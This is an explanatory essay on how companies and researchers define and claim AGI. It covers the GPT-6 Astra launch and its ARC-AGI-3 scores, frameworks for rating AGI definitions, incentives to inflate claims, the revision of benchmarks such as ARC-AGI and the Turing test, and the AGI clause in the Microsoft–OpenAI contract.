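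Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, replied to Brockman on the day of the launch. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) said the model looked like a genuine advance and welcomed its use of explicit symbolic models of unfamiliar situations, which he had recommended for years. But he objected that nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust this ability was, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. He also asked whether Astra could do any of the ten tasks in a bet he had made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. As far as he knew, no AI had done any of them.

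Marcus and Brundage treat success on at least eight of the ten tasks in their bet as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. They committed to the tasks and the pass mark years in advance, which Brockman and Huang did not do. But their test is very demanding, unlike Huang's generous one. One task is to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, which very few people could do. Another is to turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Within days of the launch, OpenAI had used Astra to do this for one very hard proof, on the Navier–Stokes equations. A system could complete fewer than eight of the tasks and still outperform the median skilled adult at most things.

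### What Astra scored

To check the claims, the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. These include the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers cannot explain, and the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Astra has no results on many of these tests. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society could offer only evidence from earlier GPT models.

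The available results are uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages are shares of each test's maximum score, and most of them do not show how many people the model outperforms. The Society also kept Astra's results separate from those of OpenAI's other systems. A stronger internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, which Astra then formalised and verified, so the discovery is weak evidence about whether Astra itself is AGI.

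The most contested result came from ARC-AGI-3, the latest test from ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation. The player enters a simple turn-based game without instructions and has to work out the controls and the goal, then reach the goal. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model.

The scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses, which are the programs that pass the game to the model and return its moves. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Across the levels of reasoning effort tested, Astra scored at least 96.7% with the adapter and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness. The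 adapter runs were also cheaper. The best score cost about $19,000 with the adapter and about $26,000 with the standard harness.

The adapter let Astra keep its own train of thought, much as a human player remembers the previous move, but it did not add any knowledge of the games. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore goes a little too far in crediting the set-up. There is a good case that the adapter measures Astra's ability more fairly. But ARC Prize uses the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, which Astra was well short of doing.

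EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% score. In the Japanese version of its launch post, OpenAI described the test as saturated, meaning the score could hardly go higher. ARC Prize published both numbers and now labels each on its leaderboard.

For the human comparison, ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level was the median number of moves among the people who completed that level. Astra, with the adapter, needed fewer moves on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence that Astra learns such games at least as efficiently as ordinary people, which ARC Prize had not expected of AI so soon. But the test does not compare Astra with skilled adults, the group that Morris and colleagues use for their Levels of AGI.

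ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated the warning for Astra. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most human work. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), by late November ARC Prize's *Results* page listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2, run with a provider adapter, at 100%. Anyone who accepted Astra's score as proof of AGI would have to accept several more systems from rival companies as AGI within three months.

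### The older case that AGI had already arrived

Some researchers have argued for years, without relying on a favourable choice of test, that AGI is already here. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued this in a 2023 essay because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Their criterion is generality, which they treat as separate from how well a system performs.

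In an interview for Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Agüera y Arcas distinguished superhuman ability from generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general because a person could ask them about anything, even though they were barely articulate. They were trained only to predict the next word, but doing this well takes much knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He suspects that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader ability. He concedes that human brains work differently, since people who lose language to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess.

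If he is right, many of today's speakers have made the label stricter, and calling a modest chatbot AGI fits the literal meaning of the term. He thinks many people who say AGI now mean what he would call ASI. His position is also consistent in a way the September claims are not. It gives no reason to announce AGI at the launch of Astra, because on this view AGI had arrived years earlier.

The claim that level never mattered is harder to accept, since both Gubrud and the researchers who popularized the term had human-level machines in mind. Even the claim to generality has critics among the field's pioneers. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should learn from far less text than a person reads, instead of training on the whole internet. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Bach, Goertzel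 and the 2023 essay agree fairly well about what the models can do, but the essay's criterion doesn't include the efficiency Bach asks for or the originality Goertzel asks for.

### Which definitions support the claim

J. E. Aguilera Briones, a researcher at the Universidad Internacional de Investigación México, has tried to make such disagreements easier to see. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, rates definitions of AGI on how well they would let independent judges settle whether a system qualifies. Each gets a low, partial or high mark on five criteria:

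- **Operationalizability:** whether competent people could turn the definition into a test and agree on the outcome.
- **Generality:** whether it requires breadth across different fields, with the fields fixed before anyone sees the results, or success in conditions for which the system had no preparation.
- **Autonomy:** whether it states clearly if the system must set its own goals. A definition that says prompted answers are enough does as well here as one that demands independence.
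- **Reference standard:** whether it specifies the people or other standard for comparison.
- **Stability:** whether the same rule gives comparable verdicts over time, without changes to suit results already known.

An unscored audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones keeps the audit separate from the scores because a company can write a technically good definition and still be a poor judge of its own product.

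The framework's main demonstration uses a composite claim, typical of the debate from 2023 to 2025, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition counts | Operational | General | Autonomy | Reference | Stable | Is the claim certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if one accepts the tasks |
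| Economic substitution, as in OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence on jobs |
| Position on a scale, as in the Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
| Profile on tests of human mental abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills, as in ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

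Only the performance-based definition can support the claim, and it sets the lowest standard. Much of the claim's appeal comes from the phrase "well-educated adult". Psychologists who test mental abilities would require a match across the whole profile, including long-term memory, where the models of 2025 did very badly. The claim uses the same comparison, but a system can meet it by winning on many separate tasks. A company that counted only the five text tasks in the invented example above would be doing the same thing.

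Some of the evidence behind the table is already out of date. The negative verdict on learning efficiency was based on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the puzzles, where the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%. Faisal reports that the winner in 2026 scored 91.25%. The verdict probably still holds, but now because the designers of the ARC tests don't treat a high score as proof.

The marks are the judgement of Aguilera Briones alone, who also chose the definitions and built the example, and who concedes that nobody has checked whether other raters would agree. They could plausibly move several marks from partial to low or high. But the main result depends more on the logic than on the marks, and anyone can check that logic by asking what each definition requires. Brockman's statement would do worse than the composite claim because it names neither tasks nor people. On the audit, OpenAI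 built the system, delivered the verdict and benefits from it.

### Why a judge with an interest gives high grades

Claiming AGI has fairly obvious rewards. Investors pay more for a share in a historic technology than in a modest improvement to office software, researchers like to work on historic projects, and only one company can be first. Musser writes that the term has steered trillions of dollars in investment. TechSpot thought Huang sounded as if he was trying to sell more chips. Claiming AGI also has drawbacks. Siegler expected Brockman's declaration to feed a growing public backlash, and a company that wants to avoid regulation may prefer to say AGI is far away.

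Economists have studied a similar temptation in schools. *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Hao and Suen, 2007) models a school that knows how good its students are and wants them to get good jobs. Employers see only the grades. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the model works.

Suppose a class of 100 has 60 strong students in a good year and 20 in a bad year. Good and bad years are equally common, and employers cannot tell which kind of year it is. They pay each graduate in proportion to the chance that the graduate is strong. An honest school would give 60 As in a good year and 20 in a bad one. If employers trusted the school to grade honestly, it could also give 60 As in a bad year, and 40 weaker students would earn a strong student's salary.

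Employers can work this out, so they discount the grade. Across one good and one bad year, an inflating school gives 120 As, of which 80 go to strong students, so an A is worth two-thirds of a strong student's salary. The school still gains by inflating in the bad year. Sixty discounted As bring the class the equivalent of 40 full salaries, while 20 honest As would show employers that the year was bad and bring only 20. Each strong student in the good year loses a third of the salary that honest grades would have earned. Some people also end up in jobs that don't suit them. Chan, Hao and Suen found that, because of this waste, the school would do better on average if it could commit to honest grading, but it can't. They also found that inflation at one school makes it easier for others to inflate.

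AI companies that grade their own models are in a similar position to schools that grade their own students, and a rival that makes more modest claims about an equally good model may look weaker than it is. One difference is that a student's ability doesn't depend on the grade, while whether a system is AGI depends on the definition chosen. The temptation to inflate is also probably stronger for AI companies. A school that inflates its grades makes its own future As less credible, but AI companies all share the term "AGI", so each bears only part of the harm from weakening it.

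Buyers of AI, by contrast, know more than the employers do. They can try Astra on their own work and read its scores, so the label should affect them less. Investors also seem to have given it little weight. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that investors did not care about Huang's statement. If they believed explosive growth was imminent, economists would expect real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates to rise, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. Investors may doubt that AGI in Huang's sense brings such growth, which would suggest that the word has lost some of its meaning.

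### Superintelligence as the next label

Companies have begun to use "superintelligence" in the same way. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX both favoured the word over "AI" on their earnings calls in autumn 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'*. Most of the new phrases put an adjective before "superintelligence", and the adjective often removes the requirement that a system be capable across many kinds of task.

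Microsoft uses the term "medical superintelligence" for its work on AI that diagnoses illness. "Diagnostic AI" would be more accurate, because diagnosis is one part of one profession. Morris and colleagues would class such a system as narrow however well it performed. Their top narrow level requires a system to outperform every human. Beating a group of generalist physicians would not be enough, because specialists in the relevant disease might still do better.

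In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI introduced the phrase "humanist superintelligence" for very capable systems that serve people, stay under control and concentrate on particular problems such as medicine or clean energy. He considers such systems safer than an unlimited one, and there are good reasons to agree, but calling them superintelligence redefines the word. Bostrom's definition excludes an AI that is brilliant in a few fields and deliberately limited elsewhere.

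Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence", from July 2025, is harder to compare because "personal" describes whom the system serves. He wrote of an AI that knows its user well and helps with that person's own goals, such as creating things or being a better friend. A system could do all of this without outperforming anyone at most cognitive tasks, and a true superintelligence could do it too. The phrase sets no minimum capability, so a customer can't tell from it which of the two is for sale.

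### Whether an upper limit would have helped

Nearly all of these disputes are about whether a system meets the minimum requirements for a tier. Marcus doubted that Astra qualified as AGI and did not complain that the tier grouped it with vastly stronger machines. The objection to "medical superintelligence" is that a system that only diagnoses patients lacks the required breadth. An upper limit on either tier would not have helped resolve these disputes, but a stated list of tasks, a reference group and a pass mark would have settled much of them.

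The open top may still help explain why people want the label, especially if AGI now brings to mind something close to superintelligence. If Brockman had used the DeepMind scale and said "Welcome to the era of Competent AGI", his claim would have sounded less grand, because the scale has three higher levels. Only the percentile that defines Competent would have made the claim testable, because people could have checked whether Astra performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks.

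Self-interest alone does not explain everything OpenAI did that week. Fried reported that the company also placed Astra in the "critical" tier for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that tier, after slowing the release for extra safety tests. That tier also has no upper limit, but testers can look for the ability it requires, which is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI was the judge in both cases, but it said what Astra had to be able to do only for the cybersecurity tier.

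## How the requirements for AGI are raised after systems meet them

Definitions of AGI also become harder to meet over time. People treat a task as a sign of intelligence until a machine does it, and then decide that the task never required intelligence. Writers on AI call this the AI effect. People may do this to avoid admitting that machines have become intelligent, but they may also be learning what intelligence involves.

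### Chess, Go and conversation

Chess used to be a proxy for thinking. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, chess suddenly mattered less in discussions of intelligence, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The same happened to Go, a more complex game, after AlphaGo defeated the world's best players. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whose argument the article summarises, thinks people want to protect their own distinction, so when a machine acquires an ability that had seemed uniquely human, they dismiss it as mechanical.

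But there is a less defensive explanation for why chess stopped counting as a test of general intelligence. People who play as well as Kasparov can also read a newspaper, plan a holiday and learn a new game, so it was natural to expect the same of a machine that could beat him. Deep Blue could do none of these things. Its victory showed that playing excellent chess does not require the other abilities that human players have.

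Conversation seemed harder to dismiss as a test of intelligence. Alan Turing argued in 1950 that if people could not tell a machine from a human by talking to both, they would have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. By the 1960s, critics were objecting that people are poor judges because they readily see a mind in simple systems. Others thought the test was too hard, since the machine has to deceive the judge while the human only has to be honest.

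*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports probably the best-known modern version of the test. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers, and registered their hypotheses in advance. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, then judged after five minutes which was human. Some language models received only brief instructions and background facts. Others were also told to play a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and rarely writes more than five words.

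| AI system | Share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the teenager | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing the teenager | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, brief instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, brief instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, brief instructions | 21% |

Interrogators who guessed at random would mistake the machine for the human half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 in its teenage role more often than that, so it seemed more human to them than the actual humans did. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check whether the interrogators were guessing, and its low score shows that they weren't.

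Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they judged a witness to be human because it did *not* know something, they were usually right, so a model had to hide much of its knowledge to pass. Some interrogators thought ELIZA was human because they did not expect an AI to be so rude. Jones and Bergen concluded that the Turing test measures how humanlike a system is, and that intelligence is only part of that. They did not dismiss the result as a trick, though, because a model could win only by seeming more human than a real person in a direct comparison.

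Scientific American noted that the Turing test pass received little news coverage. In Levels of AGI, Morris and colleagues had already set the test aside, arguing that language models had passed some versions of it and that it often shows how easy people are to fool.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests have a better-documented history of revisions, because their makers published the reasons for each new version. François Chollet introduced the first in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule, such as "objects fall down", turns the first grid into the second. The player must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is different, so memorising answers should not help.

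| Version | What the player does | AI scores early on | Later AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infers a rule from pairs of grids | 20% (2020) | 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Infers several rules that interact | 3% (May 2025) | 91.25% (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Works out the controls and goal of a game | Below 1% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up (September 2026) |

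Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, yet the best score on the first version of ARC-AGI rose only from 20% to about 34%. Systems that adapted to each puzzle during the test then reached about 55% in the 2024 competition. About a month later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. The higher score cost about $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

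Chollet and his colleagues started work on a replacement in late 2021, before o3, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025). The paper lists several flaws in the original benchmark. The entries in the 2020 competition had together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by brute-force search through possible programs. The organisers had also used the same 100 hidden puzzles in four competitions and given entrants about 10,000 scores, each of which revealed a little about the answers.

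ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but made the rules harder to find. A player might have to crop a picture, resize the objects in it and fit them into matching holes. The released version of o3, at a medium setting, scored 53% on the old puzzles but 3% on the new ones. By the end of 2025, a commercial system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54%, at $30 per puzzle, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Faisal reported that a year later four teams in the annual competition passed 85%, the score ARC Prize had set for its grand prize.

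The third version responded to a different worry, ARC Prize's suspicion that AI developers, deliberately or not, had trained their models on enormous numbers of similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful attempts, until almost everything about a new puzzle is familiar. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives only one example as evidence. While working on a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours by the numbers that ARC uses for them, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This is hard to explain unless the model had been trained on plenty of ARC material.

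ARC-AGI-3 uses games, most of them private and unlike the public samples. Its scoring also rewards efficiency. If an efficient human player finishes a level in h moves and the AI needs a moves, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level. An AI that needs twice as many moves as the human scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Beating the human baseline adds almost nothing, and the total cannot exceed 100%.

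Every version of ARC-AGI has a maximum score, which made revision necessary because a test stops being informative once systems get close to its maximum. The first version lasted about five years, the second roughly one, and the third less than six months. This counts against the idea that people raise the requirements for AGI because there is no upper limit.

### How easy "easy for humans" is

ARC Prize's design rule for all three versions is "easy for humans, hard for AI". The designers looked for tasks that current systems could not do, which partly explains why AI scores are low on a new version. o3's drop from 53% to 3% does not mean that the model got worse, or that ARC-AGI-2 is a fairer sample of what people do all day.

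*Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI, but the human figure described a group. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game if at least two of them finished it. For ARC-AGI-2, it similarly required at least two people to solve each puzzle. Participants solved only 66% of the test grids they attempted, so a typical individual would have scored well below 100%. An AI that failed a third of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles would have looked deficient compared with the group, even though it did about as well as an average participant.

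This matters for high-scoring systems, which can outperform most of the people who took the test and still fall short of the advertised human score. It doesn't explain the early results, because 3% is far below 66%.

### What the makers said a pass would show

In 2019, Chollet proposed that people could program a human-level ARC solver just by showing it a handful of examples, and that it would have a scope "close to that of human cognition". His evidence was that people's scores on intelligence tests, which resemble ARC, predict how well they do at other cognitive tasks. This argument has the same weakness as the expectation about chess, since abilities that occur together in people may not occur together in machines. *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) raised the problem nine months before o3's result, arguing that a system could reason well enough to solve ARC and still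 lack other components of intelligence.

By December 2024, ARC Prize was making more modest claims for its test. It wrote that the test was "not an acid test for AGI", and that it had repeated this dozens of times during the year. Chollet proposed a different sign of AGI, which is that nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. No single test can show this, because it depends on test designers trying and failing to create such tasks, and a more inventive designer might always succeed.

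The statements about ARC-AGI-3 were less consistent. ARC Prize wrote on its website that people could declare that AGI had arrived when an artificial system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, presented its human results as proof that AGI had not arrived, calling the dataset "the receipt". The Decoder reported that Chollet argued a true AGI would eventually solve the games because normal people can. By that argument, a system must be able to solve the games to be AGI, but solving them is not enough to show that it is.

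When GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline in September 2026, ARC Prize declined to call it AGI and said it had warned at the launch that saturating its test would not be proof. The launch announcement contains no such warning, though the foundation may have given it elsewhere. Someone who had read only the website could reasonably have expected the result to count as AGI, although a closer reader would have noticed that learning one kind of game efficiently is not the same as learning efficiently in general.

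ARC Prize also made one change that helped the systems. It had planned to report official scores without any special software around the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that this handicapped its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning. From September, ARC Prize reported results both ways. The change was defensible, but it followed a complaint from a company unhappy with its score, so revisions made under pressure can help systems as well as hinder them.

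### A benchmark that never closes

ARC Prize replaces its test from time to time. Morris and colleagues instead propose a "living benchmark" for AGI, with an agreed procedure for adding tasks, because they argue that nobody can list every task a general intelligence might do. A system would have to do well on the added tasks too.

They leave the pass mark open but expect it to be below 100%. They also let testers rule a system out by finding ordinary tasks that it can't do. Read strictly, these two rules conflict, because a single failed task can rule a system out only if the pass mark is 100%.

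The way testers choose new tasks can determine whether a system still counts as an AGI. Suppose a system passes 95 of 100 tasks, the pass mark is 90%, and testers add 20 tasks. If they pick the new tasks at random from the same broad range, the system should pass about 19 of them and keep a score of about 95%. If they search for 20 tasks that it fails, its score falls to 95 out of 120, or 79%, and it loses its AGI status even though it has not changed. Both procedures "add tasks as systems improve", but only random selection gives an unbiased estimate of how general the system is. Searching for failures helps engineers find remaining weaknesses, but it biases the score.

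Morris and colleagues describe a stopping point. Once a system passes most of the benchmark, including the tasks that testers add, any remaining failures may be too specialised or unusual to matter in practice. Chollet's rule about easy tasks sets a similar stopping point. Neither rule specifies who decides when the search has gone on long enough, so a sceptic can always ask for another round.

### Evasion or learning

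A friend of Scientific American's writer objected that someone from 1995 who saw today's AI would probably call it humanlike or better, and that people today would say the same if they did not keep raising the requirements. If no achievement could persuade those who deny that AI is humanlike, their view does not depend on evidence.

The best defense of raising a requirement after a system meets it is that the test may have been less informative than it seemed. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a new system a 10% chance of being generally intelligent, and believes that a general system would pass a certain test 90% of the time and a narrow one only 1% of the time. A pass should raise the 10% to about 91%. If researchers then discover a shortcut that lets narrow systems pass 60% of the time, the same pass should raise the 10% to only about 14%. It is reasonable to change one's mind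 about the test in this case, provided there is evidence of the shortcut. Someone who assumes there was a shortcut only because a machine passed makes it impossible for any test to refute their view that the machine lacks general intelligence.

In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 makes a similar distinction, using an idea from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe kept adding circles to their model of the planets' orbits, which explained old observations but predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, Newtonian astronomers also adjusted their model by proposing an unseen planet, but they calculated where it should be, and an observer found Neptune there. On this view, good critics of AI build a new test that could prove them wrong, instead of only explaining why the last result doesn't count.

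gus1365199 puts the ARC-AGI series in the good category, and wrote this while the leading models still scored below 1% on the third version. What happened next supports the judgement. ARC Prize had predicted that AI would need many more moves than people even when it solved a game, and after Astra it reported that the prediction had failed. But the Lakatos test is generous to anyone who keeps producing new benchmarks. A designer could make falsifiable predictions every year, lose every time, and never have to say what would count as AGI.

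### Marcus, Hassabis and the height of the bar

Gary Marcus says that others have moved the goalposts and he has not. He defines AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to or beyond those of humans. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, he reports that Goertzel and Legg approved this wording in 2023. He accuses OpenAI of replacing flexibility with economic value, and points out that separate narrow systems could take over every job without any of them being general. He also accuses Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of fitting the definition to whatever current systems did.

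Marcus's wording has been stable, but "comparable to human intelligence" needs tests, and those have changed. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis first proposed five: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Morris and colleagues thought that failing some of these might rule out AGI but doubted that passing them would establish it. The ten tasks in Marcus's later bet with Miles Brundage leave out the cooking and add much harder work. They fall roughly into three groups:

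- **Things many people can do:** follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve puzzles in it.
- **Skilled work:** write short biographies without inventing facts; write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description; convert arbitrary proofs into checkable form.
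- **Prizewinning work:** write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

Brundage wins the bet if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Three of the tasks require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, so AI must do at least one of those to reach eight. Brundage would still lose if AI could do only the other seven by understanding films and novels, mastering new games, and working reliably as a biographer, lawyer, programmer and mathematician, though hardly any human has ever had all those skills.

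Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an even harder test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis wants AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, and Einstein's work shows that this range includes such a discovery. This standard compares a system with the best person who ever attempted each task, and almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed the test.

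People who set such tests can be accused of describing superintelligence and calling it AGI. Scientific American made this point sarcastically by listing winning literary prizes, doing doctoral-level mathematics and getting rich from trading shares among the new requirements, as if every human could do them. Agüera y Arcas makes the same complaint about how people use the term "AGI" today. On the Levels of AGI scale, a system that equalled the greatest human in every field would be at the edge of Level 5, three levels above the level that fits Legg's definition of AGI.

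Whether the charge is fair depends on what failing the test means. A very hard test is harmless if passing it is enough to establish AGI but isn't required. A system that derived general relativity from the physics of 1911 would have shown remarkable originality, but one that failed might still be an AGI by an ordinary standard. Marcus and Brundage use their tasks this way, since they call success strong evidence and do not say that every AGI must manage it. If Hassabis means that a system has to pass before it counts as AGI, then the charge is right, and his requirement is much stricter than the "Competent" level in his own company's scale.

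### Telling justified revision from evasion

Three questions help to separate the two kinds of revision:

1. Did the people who now reject the old criterion say beforehand that meeting it would be enough?
2. Would the flaw they have found be a flaw whoever had passed, and is there evidence of it besides the pass?
3. Have they fixed the new criterion before the next results come in?

Someone who revises a requirement honestly can answer yes to the first question, but must then admit that the old claim was wrong. The other two questions are harder to evade. It is suspicious if a flaw in a test is noticed only when a particular machine passes, and a critic who won't name the next criterion can never be shown to be wrong.

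For the Turing test, the answer to the first question varies from person to person. Turing came close to saying that a pass would be enough, while other philosophers rejected the idea decades before a machine passed. The test's reliance on human judges is a real flaw, and it doesn't depend on language models. ELIZA, a program that nobody considers intelligent, fooled interrogators in 23% of its games, and critics had described the weakness of human judges when ELIZA was new. But most people who have abandoned the test haven't replaced it with anything definite. Jones and Bergen suggest longer conversations, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers, which would make the test harder, without claiming that a system that passed would be intelligent. Dropping the test was justified, but anyone who drops it and still denies that any current system is AGI has to say what would change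 their mind.

The replacement of ARC-AGI-1 is a better example of how to raise a requirement. Chollet's 2019 paper made strong claims about what a human-level solver would mean, and he and his colleagues could have retracted them more plainly. But for months before o3's result, they had been saying that passing the test would not prove a system was AGI. The test's weakness to brute-force search had been known since 2020 and had nothing to do with OpenAI. ARC-AGI-2 was published with human results while the best systems still scored about 3% on it, so anyone could see the new standard before systems came close to meeting it.

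It is too early to judge the replacement of ARC-AGI-3. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports that in March 2026 ARC Prize was already planning yearly releases up to a fifth version, so the decision to make a replacement was not a reaction to Astra. The limitations that the foundation now stresses, such as fixed rules and definite goals, were in the games from the start and would limit what any system's score could prove. Because the foundation exists to measure the distance to AGI, it has some interest in there being a distance left, though much less than a company has in selling its model.

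ARC Prize has not settled on the new criterion, but it says it is exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. If the next version tests for recursive self-improvement, it will break the rule that ordinary people must find the tasks easy, because few people could improve a leading AI model. A system's failure will then no longer show that it lacks something ordinary people have.

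## What happened when a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on AGI

From 2019 until April 2026, AGI was a term in a commercial contract. Microsoft paid for the right to use OpenAI's technology, and it stood to lose at least part of that right once OpenAI reached AGI. The two companies reportedly added a profit criterion in 2023, agreed on a panel of experts in 2025, and removed the term from the contract in 2026.

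| Version | Who could declare AGI | Criterion | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI | A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's licence would not cover the AGI |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI | The system must also be able to earn early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion | Microsoft would lose access to later models, though accounts conflict |
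| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agreed | Not published | Microsoft would lose its share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive rights and its access to research methods, but keep models and products through 2032 |
| February 2026 | No change | No change | No change |
| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing; payments run to 2030 and the licence to 2032 |

### The 2019 wording

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in return for exclusive cloud-computing rights and a commercial licence. When it announced the deal, OpenAI offered to license only "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the licences would fund the work on AGI, and that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. OpenAI also controlled when the exclusion of AGI would take effect, because its board "determines when we've attained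 AGI", as OpenAI wrote in an account of its governance quoted by Fortune (2024).

The contract stayed confidential until spring 2026, when the 36-page agreement became public as a trial exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that OpenAI had abandoned its non-profit mission. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

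This is the definition in OpenAI's charter, except that the charter refers to "systems" and the contract to "a system". A collection of specialised programs that together did most jobs better than people might count as AGI under the charter but not under the contract, which seems to require a single system that can do all of those jobs.

Neither text explains how to measure "most". If, hypothetically, office work made up 40% of hours worked and 55% of wages, a system that outperformed people at all office work and no physical work would do most economically valuable work measured by wages, but less than half measured by hours. Under the definition, OpenAI's lawyers could have defended the first reading and Microsoft's lawyers the second.

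### The $100 billion criterion

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement had added a financial condition. OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors could claim. Those profits were about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given to investors (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

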